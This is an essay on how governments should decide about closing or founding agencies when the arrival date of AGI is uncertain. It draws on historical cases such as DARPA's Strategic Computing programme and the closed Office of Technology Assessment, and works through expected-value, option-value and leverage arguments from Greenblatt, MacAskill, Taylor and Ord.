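An earlier forecast failed but still contributed to the development of driverless taxis. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to advance AI, chips and computer design together, according to War on the Rocks. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the programme's main history. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists what DARPA offered the armed forces: a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The programme also drew support from fear that Japan would dominate AI, as the AI Now Institute notes.

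Robert Kahn, one of the programme's architects, thought it rather foolish to promise specific applications from research whose results nobody could predict. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits that willingness for much of his success in selling the programme to Washington. Kahn's doubts were justified. The Navy's Pacific Fleet did use some of the planning software, but the Army's vehicle could do little more than follow a road slowly, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. AI Now calls the programme a failure even by its own goals.

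That judgement covers the promises better than it covers the research. The vehicle project developed ways of combining cameras and laser scanners that later driverless cars also used. It supported a group at Carnegie Mellon University that went on to compete in DARPA's desert races for robot cars in 2004 and 2005, and veterans of those races started the Google project that became Waymo. The Army got no useful robot vehicle by 1993, but the public got driverless taxis about 30 years later. (Other research contributed far more to the taxis, so the programme can't claim all the credit.)

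The equipment did not stay useful for as long as the knowledge did. Under Ronald Ohlander, DARPA helped AI researchers acquire expensive computers. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* calls the results much more mixed than those of MOSIS, a service that made experimental chips cheaper. Many AI laboratories of the time relied on specialised machines, which cheap general-purpose workstations soon caught up with. Anyone who bought a specialised machine in 1984 faced a problem that Gottbrath and colleagues later analysed, which is whether to buy a computer now or wait for a better one.

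Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what might have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead, pointing out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding during the same years. The example partly undermines the case for spending more on networks, since Berners-Lee evidently did not need the money and DARPA had already paid for the network that grew into the internet.

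The programme spent roughly $100 million a year, well under 0.1% of US defence spending. The less obvious harm came when expectations collapsed. In the late 1980s DARPA cut much of its AI funding, just as the market for specialised AI computers was failing, and researchers who had built careers on the boom had to find other work. A government that founds an institution on an exaggerated forecast may later cut it too deeply out of disappointment.

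### An office that Congress never reopened

The closure of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a useful case because so many people have tried to reverse it, although the closure had nothing to do with a forecast of automation. Congress created the office in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. In 1995 the office had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, and had produced nearly 750 reports and other publications, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That year the new Republican majority in Congress cut off its funding to keep a promise to reduce congressional staff. Greenberg, in *Bring Back OTA*, also blames political pique.

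Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so legislators could revive the office just by funding it. In 2001 Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, introduced a revival bill that largely reused the 1972 law, according to Physics Today's *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress*. That bill and later attempts failed. The office was still shut when the history site Bunk marked the thirtieth anniversary of its closure.

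Some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) moved to GAO, Congress's auditor, which published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a new GAO science office that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. That would replace much of the lost capacity, about 25 years after OTA closed.

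Staffing is the most obvious obstacle to reopening an office like this. Laid-off staff find other jobs within months, and the best of them may have no reason to return by the time a government changes its mind. Low pay already drives scientifically trained staff away from Congress, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. New recruits can have the same degrees, but a closed office has no experienced staff to teach them the work.

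Much of what those colleagues know is tacit. They have never written it down and perhaps could not. An OTA analyst had to know which engineer would admit a design's flaws, and how to word a finding so that both parties would trust it. Old reports show the finished wording but not how the analyst arrived at it.

American nuclear weapons engineers learned how much written records can leave out when they tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material for warheads, after a gap of more than a decade. The government had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left. The engineers eventually found that the original material had worked because of an impurity that the modern process removed. The earlier workers had not known it mattered. The problem delayed the refurbishment of warheads by about a year, even though the government badly wanted the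 material and was willing to pay for it.

The technology office did not have that kind of political support. When Physics Today examined the question, only 17 of the 535 members of Congress had a background related to science and technology policy, not counting medical professionals. A working agency has staff who can explain its value and members of Congress who have used its reports, but after 25 years hardly anyone in Congress remembered working with the OTA, and GAO had begun doing a similar job. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing bodies. Physics Today says the OTA's long absence weighed heavily in the academy's advice against reviving it, while Sargent's report says the academy never evaluated revival because Congress had been building up GAO's work. On either account, closing the office had created a reason not to reopen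 it.

Congress may also have been right not to revive OTA. GAO's office might now serve members just as well, and nobody can show that more OTA reports would have led to better laws. The case is evidence only of how hard it was to reverse the closure of one small office that few voters supported. Agencies that survive can recover much faster when money returns, as the IRS did in fiscal 2024. It still had experienced employees to train the new ones, and its buildings, records and legal powers were already in use.

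### How far the cases apply to AGI

In all of these cases except the OTA, automation at least partly fell short of expectations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. Machines have taken over some jobs almost completely. Works in Progress reports that they make 94% of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A company that had stopped training human moderators in 2016 might have had problems for a few years, but it would have needed far fewer moderators later.

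Radiology may also be unusually protected from automation. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites billing and liability as barriers. In a sample of ten AI products, only one had its own billing code, and doctors could use that code only if a human also did some of the work. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover mistakes by AI. A government that wanted to automate a benefits office would face fewer such barriers because it writes many of the rules, though claimants could still challenge the result in court.

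The largest difference is that most older radiology systems could answer only one question about one kind of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover an ordinary day. An AGI could read every kind of scan, compare it with the patient's history and discuss it with the surgeon. Today's general models are much closer to this than CheXNet was, so their developers have less of the job left to automate.

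Generality also changes an economic argument that has so far protected radiologists. If machines take over a share a of the human time each scan requires, and the number of scans rises by a factor g, the demand for radiologists changes by a factor of

g × (1 − a).

Works in Progress cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader objected that the rest included meals, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't do, so the share for a typical radiologist may be higher. If AI took over all of that 36%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans rose by 56%. Such growth is possible, since imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, when digital systems made scans faster to read. But if AI took over 95% of the whole job, the number of scans would have to rise 20-fold.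 Radiology's record so far is therefore good evidence about AI that does part of a job but weak evidence about AI that does nearly all of it.

The delays in training and rebuilding apply to AGI with fewer caveats. If a hospital stops training doctors because it expects AGI in 2029, and AGI comes in 2035, new doctors will take just as long to train, however general the eventual system is. Hinton was one of the best-informed people about neural networks when he gave his advice. Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, which makes a repeat of his mistake less likely but would not shorten the wait for new doctors if it happened.

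Better AI could speed up some kinds of rebuilding even if it fell short of AGI. It could teach recruits, search an agency's old files and draft reports, so a revived OTA might need fewer than 200 people. But it could recover what departed employees never recorded only by working it out again. Congress would also still have to vote for the money, and Holt's bills did not fail for lack of analysts.

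## How to decide when the date is uncertain

If a government closes an agency because it expects AGI, and AGI comes late, the government has to rebuild the agency or do without it. If AGI comes on time, the government may benefit from having closed the agency early. A little algebra shows how likely AGI must be to come on time for early closure to be worth the risk. The values here are hypothetical, so they show which quantities matter most, not what any real agency is worth.

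### When closing an agency early pays

Suppose a government is thinking of closing an agency now because AGI may be able to do its work within some period, such as the current presidential term. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in that period. If it does, the government gains G from having cleared the way. If it doesn't, the government pays L to rebuild. In either case the public loses D, the value of the agency's services in the meantime, less what the government saves on salaries. Compared with keeping the agency, the expected gain from closing it is

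p × G − (1 − p) × L − D,

which is positive when

p > (L + D) / (G + L).

With G = 10, L = 20 and D = 2, the threshold is 22/30, or about 73%.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts would arrive during the current presidential term. At that probability, G would have to exceed about 59, almost three times the cost of rebuilding, for the closure to be worthwhile.

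Newer forecasts from Kokotajlo's group are higher. In November its members put the chance of such AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The term runs for another year after that, so the most confident of them may well put the chance by the end of the term above 73%. But according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, those forecasts ignore any government slowdown, and earlier ones were unclear about whether they did, so even the 28% is ambiguous. An official also needs to estimate the chance that AI will be doing this agency's work by the end of the period, which is probably lower.

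The easiest mistake is to include too much in G, which should count only what the government gains by closing the agency before AGI arrives instead of after. AGI might be enormously useful to the people the agency serves, but they would get most of that benefit whether the agency closed two years before AGI or a month after. Suppose replacing the agency is worth 10 in total, and a government that waited for AGI would lose only 3 of that because closing an office takes time. Then G is 3, and the threshold rises to about 96%.

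If the government lost less than 2 by waiting, the threshold would be above 100%. The government would then do better to keep the agency until AGI arrived, even if it knew the date for certain, because the public would lose more from the gap in service than anyone would gain from the head start. Knowing that AGI will arrive is therefore not enough to justify cutting the agency beforehand.

D can also be negative, if an agency's services are worth less than its salaries. If L is 20 and D is −20, the threshold falls to zero, and the government should close the agency whatever it believes about AGI.

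### When founding a new one pays

Now suppose that a new institution costs 1, brings a benefit of 10 if AGI arrives in the period, and is worth nothing otherwise. Founding it is worthwhile if the probability of AGI in the period exceeds 10%. At Kokotajlo's 28%, the expected net gain is 1.8. Somebody with that forecast should therefore found this institution and keep the old agency, since building can be justified at a much lower probability of AGI than cutting.

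The threshold is even lower if the institution does some good when AGI is late, as a team that tests today's models would. If that benefit were worth 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 5%. But some early measures do harm when AGI is late, and the chip export controls might be one of them. A measure that cost 1 and did 3 of harm in that case would be worth taking only if the probability of early AGI were above 31%.

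The gap between 73% and 10% arises because the example's values make the new institution cheap and the old one expensive to replace. A government could close a small advisory committee and reconvene it within a month, so L might be 1 and D close to zero. With G at 10, closing the committee would be worthwhile at any probability above 9%. A crash programme that cost 8 for the same benefit of 10 would need a probability of 80%.

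### Keeping the choice open

Both thresholds assume that the government decides only once. Usually it can decide again later, when it knows more, but an irreversible choice removes that chance. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping that chance in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and called it quasi-option value, though many writers now call it option value.

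A planner who leaves wild land alone can still develop it next year, but a planner who develops it cannot get the wilderness back. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. For a planner who waits to find out, preserving the forest is worth 320 if it contains the information and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it then is worth 140 either way. That planner can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

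If X is the later value of preserving the land and Y the later value of developing it, the option value is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect by choosing after learning the facts, and the second is what the planner can expect by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the result does not depend on disliking risk, so even a minister who enjoys a gamble has a reason to wait.

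Suppose the chance of AGI is 75%, just enough to justify closing the agency with the 73% threshold, but the government could instead wait and close it promptly once AGI arrived. The table gives the expected value of each plan compared with closing the agency today.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Close the agency now | 0 |
| Keep it permanently | −0.5 |
| Keep it for now and close it at the end of the period, whatever happens | 2 |
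| Keep it for now and close it only if AGI has arrived | 7 |

A minister who compared only the first two plans would close the agency. The last plan is much better because it avoids the cost of rebuilding in the 25% of cases where AGI is late. The last two plans differ by 5. This is the option value, and it comes entirely from checking whether AGI has arrived before acting.

Fisher stresses that the option is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something by waiting, and that the information is valuable only if the decision-maker can still act on it. An agency that still has its staff and tests new AI systems meets both conditions.

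If the uncertainty about AI lasts until the events themselves begin, as Ord expects, waiting is less useful for deciding whether to found an institution than for deciding whether to close one. A government that waits to found a testing institute will learn too late to hire anyone. Waiting can still have some value, because founding an institution commits money that the government may not get back. Fisher shows that a firm deciding whether to build a factory, which can also gain by waiting, faces a problem with the same mathematics as the wilderness problem.

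Economists' estimates of option value vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forests correctly. In another study, of 158 people asked about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price they put on losing the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Given the Costa Rican result, an official assessing an agency should probably find out what its services are worth before calculating an option value.

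### When keeping an institution closes options

Waiting can be irreversible too. In the OECD's example, a government that delays climate spending because it might not recover the money allows warming it can't undo. Keeping an agency open can also limit later choices. The agency may sign a ten-year contract for software that is soon obsolete, or recruit young people into a profession that will have disappeared by the time they are 35. If only the agency may lawfully decide claims, nobody else can try a different method, and the government learns nothing by waiting.

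Governments can deal with most of these problems without closing anything. They can sign shorter contracts, warn recruits about the risk, and let an outside team process a sample of claims with AI.

A political objection is harder to answer. An agency has employees, clients and friends in the legislature, and they may fight hardest once the threat to it is real. Somebody who thinks AGI is coming might therefore want to close the agency while there are votes to do it. Let c be the chance that the government could still close the agency after AGI arrived. The value of keeping it for now, compared with closing it today, is then

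D + (1 − p) × L − p × (1 − c) × G.

With the same values and p at 75%, this is positive as long as c is above about 7%, so closing now is better only if a later closure is almost impossible. But if p is 90%, c has to be above 56%, and the political argument becomes serious. If p is 28%, keeping the agency is better even if the government could never close it.

Recent American experience suggests that c is not close to zero. The government removed nearly all of USAID's staff in about a year, whereas attempts to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment have failed for three decades. Legislators who fear that an agency will entrench itself can also give it an expiry date, so that it closes unless they vote to keep it.

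### Leverage

Researchers and donors who work on AI risk must similarly choose between spending limited time and money on preparing for AGI in 2027 and preparing for it in 2040. They need to consider both the probability of each date and their leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if AGI arrived then. A less likely date can still deserve more work if that work would achieve much more.

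Ryan Greenblatt argued for focusing on short timelines in a comment on Ord's essay. Rob Wiblin read the comment to Ord in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Greenblatt argues that if AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. They can also aim their work better, because the companies and methods involved will be much like today's. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, and that people think more clearly about present conditions. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and to do little harm, if AGI comes late.

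One rough estimate starts from Greenblatt's view of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. It multiplies each period's share by a guess at leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| When people make the decisions | Share of importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
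| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose a safety agency could either put its specialists to work at once or spend 2027 and 2028 training them, which would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Training is slightly better with the unweighted shares (1.4 × 45 = 63, against 60 for starting at once) but much worse with the weighted ones (60 against 87). The agency would therefore do more good by starting at once with less-trained specialists, because much of the weight falls in 2027 and 2028.

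The leverage figures are very uncertain because they come from a 2024 survey on a somewhat different question. Halving the first figure, from 3 to 1.5, would reduce the weight on the years before 2029 from 44% to 28%.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already challenged the argument for prioritizing short timelines in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They agree that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will be working on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is probably higher. But people who have more time can prepare better. The effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people working on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It would also understand the problem better and have more good projects to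 fund.

Their most original point concerns what happens after people avoid a takeover. Work that prevents one is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. For arrival at time t, the value of such work is roughly

P(t) × R(t) × V(t),

where P is the probability of arrival then, R is how much the work reduces the chance of a takeover, and V is how good the future would be without one. Leverage is R × V, and MacAskill and Taylor think most discussions leave out V.

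They estimated V by multiplying four probabilities for each date on which AI might fully automate AI research. The first is the chance of avoiding a concentration of power so extreme that fewer than 20 people control nearly everything. The others are the chances of avoiding other catastrophes, of having people with good enough values in charge, and of those people reasoning their way to a good outcome together. V is low for very early dates mainly because a small group might seize power during a fast, chaotic transition, and for very late dates mainly because China would have more influence. They concluded that V is about 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027.

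A project that could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to have the same leverage. MacAskill and Taylor think that people who can already do good research or policy work may well achieve the larger reduction, so they should concentrate on short timelines. They think donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They tentatively recommend still longer timelines for work on making the future better in other ways.

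The 30% to 50% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. For 2027, Taylor estimated V at 0.21 and MacAskill at 0.044, mostly because they disagreed about whether the people in charge would have good enough values (57% against 16%). They agree much more closely on the ratios between dates than on V for any one date, but they admit that on a different day they could easily have ranked 2027 highest. Their more lasting contribution is including V in the formula.

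### Does the argument apply to a state?

Greenblatt, MacAskill and Taylor advise people who add a little to what others already do. A donor who funds only short-timeline projects can leave the rest to other donors, but nobody can take over the work a government neglects. The roofer with the back injury needs a decision on her disability claim in 2027 whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048, and if it arrives in 2048, she will need 20 more years of payments.

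The point about neglected problems also applies differently to a state. MacAskill and Taylor expect governments to spend more on AI safety if AGI comes late, which is one reason a donor would have less to contribute then. If a government ignored late arrival for the same reason, it would be skipping the spending that the reasoning assumes.

The 44% is also not a budget share, because leverage describes what the next dollar or hour of work would achieve, and that changes as spending rises. An agency's first hundred model testers will probably find more problems than its next thousand. Leverage also leaves out what people lose when the money comes from a service they already use, so the threshold for cuts includes D.

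Even a full expected-value calculation can hide who gains and who loses. If the government closes a benefits office, taxpayers may share a gain of 10 if AGI arrives, but people too ill to work bear much of the loss if it doesn't.

A government still cannot ignore short timelines, because it must serve its people in every outcome, including one where AGI arrives next year and they are least prepared. For new money already committed to AI safety, the argument about leverage applies to a government much as it does to a donor. The government could reasonably tell its safety institute to give the possibility of AGI in 2028 more attention than its probability alone would justify.

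### Planning for the whole range

Ord's Forethought essay divides Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by presidential term. The forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. An official who planned only for the most likely term, the next one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord therefore advises governments to plan for every date that informed people find credible.

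Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. Experts put the chance of an eruption next year at 20%, but the mayor carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said the town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But if the town stops there and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

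For AI, the evacuation plan might be a law that lets a minister halt a dangerous model, and a few people who can tell when to use it. The earthworks might be a treaty on superintelligence or a new approach to making AI safe, either of which could take ten years.

Ord distinguishes between hedging against early AGI and betting on it. Hedging means giving early AGI somewhat more attention than its probability warrants, because people will be least ready for it. Betting means neglecting the possibility that AGI comes late. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more than they do, but he worries that some people who already work on AI risk have started to bet.

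Closing an agency because AGI is expected in 2028 is a bet in this sense, since it leaves the agency's clients with nothing if AGI arrives later. Keeping the agency and paying a small team to test AI on its files is a hedge. The size of a change matters as well as its direction. A government could call moving a third of its medical researchers into AI safety a hedge, but patients who depend on their research might consider it a bet.

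Long projects often survive this kind of planning. Ord had once thought it was too late to write another book. A book needs about five years from the first idea to having a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He would therefore lose about 20% of the book's expected value, which still leaves 80%. In general, if a slow project would do m times as much good as a quick one, and q is the chance that AI arrives before it pays off, the slow project is better when

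m × (1 − q) > 1.

With q at 20%, m needs to be only 1.25. Even with q at 50%, a slow project is worth choosing if it would do more than twice as much good as the quick one. Ord's examples of slow projects, such as founding an organisation or a field of research, may do ten times as much good as the alternatives.

In the main reply to this, Greenblatt comments that the calculation includes the chance that a project finishes too late, but not the higher leverage of work aimed at an early date. If the quick project also has three times the leverage, as in the estimate for the years before 2029, m might need to be closer to 4 than to 1.25. Greenblatt concludes that most people should focus on short timelines.

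Ord told Wiblin that he agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points and had perhaps paid too much attention to the danger of finishing late. But he doesn't think the points apply to everyone. He said someone with a good chance of holding a senior government post on AI by 2035 should probably keep working towards it, and that Yoshua Bengio would be making a mistake if he dropped his attempt to develop a fundamentally safer kind of AI for something quicker. In the essay, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

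Greenblatt's claim that short-timeline work does little harm if AGI is late applies much more to some government decisions than to others. If a government hires model testers to prepare for AGI and it doesn't come, they can still test the AI systems that do. But if a government dismisses examiners because it expects AGI soon, it won't have them to rely on if AGI is late.

Planning for late arrival also affects how to design an institution. Ord points out that nine years ago the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only just appearing. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, or governments may have taken it over. Unemployment might be above 10%, and voters might want AI slowed down for its own sake. An agency whose only power is a voluntary agreement with six named companies could then have no power over the models that matter, because other developers would be building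 them. A law giving the agency access to any sufficiently capable system, whoever owned it, would stay useful for longer.

Ord suggests that someone should start listing the projects people would wish they had begun if they turned out to have 10 or 15 years. In the interview, Wiblin proposed working out what a government should do when there is no work left for people. As far as he knew, no organisation had made this its main job.

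### Regret

Wiblin and Ord also discussed why people avoid slow projects even when the arithmetic favours them. An author might finish a manuscript after three and a half years and see transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. Imagining how terrible that would feel can be enough to stop someone from starting. Ord thinks people should decide by how much good the book can be expected to do, rather than by asking "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?"

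He added that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding by regret. That goes a little too far, because decision theorists have long studied minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. If the government keeps the agency with the 73% threshold and AGI arrives, it misses a net gain of 8. If it closes the agency and AGI doesn't arrive, it loses 22. Minimax regret therefore favours keeping the agency. It also favours founding the new institution, since the worst regret is 1 for founding it and 9 for not doing so.

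The strongest reason to accept Ord's objection is that the rule gives those answers whatever the probability of AGI. If the chance of AGI were 1%, the new institution would have an expected loss of 0.9, but the rule would still favour it. If the chance were 99% and the government had to close the agency in advance to get the full gain of 10, closing it would bring an expected gain of 7.7, but the rule would still favour keeping it.

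Minimax regret is more attractive when people cannot agree on a probability. For these two decisions, it gives the same answer as expected value for any chance of AGI between 10% and 73%, a range that covers many of the forecasts people hold. Within that range, an official can follow the rule without first settling the argument about Kokotajlo's numbers.

Ministers have to consider blame as well as regret, and blame isn't proportional to the size of the loss. Voters can see an idle AGI institute and its budget, but they are less likely to notice that a government failed to found one. A minister who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment may therefore build too little. The same minister might keep an agency long after AI could do its work better, because people are more likely to remember one person wrongly refused a pension by a machine than a thousand who got the right answer a month sooner.
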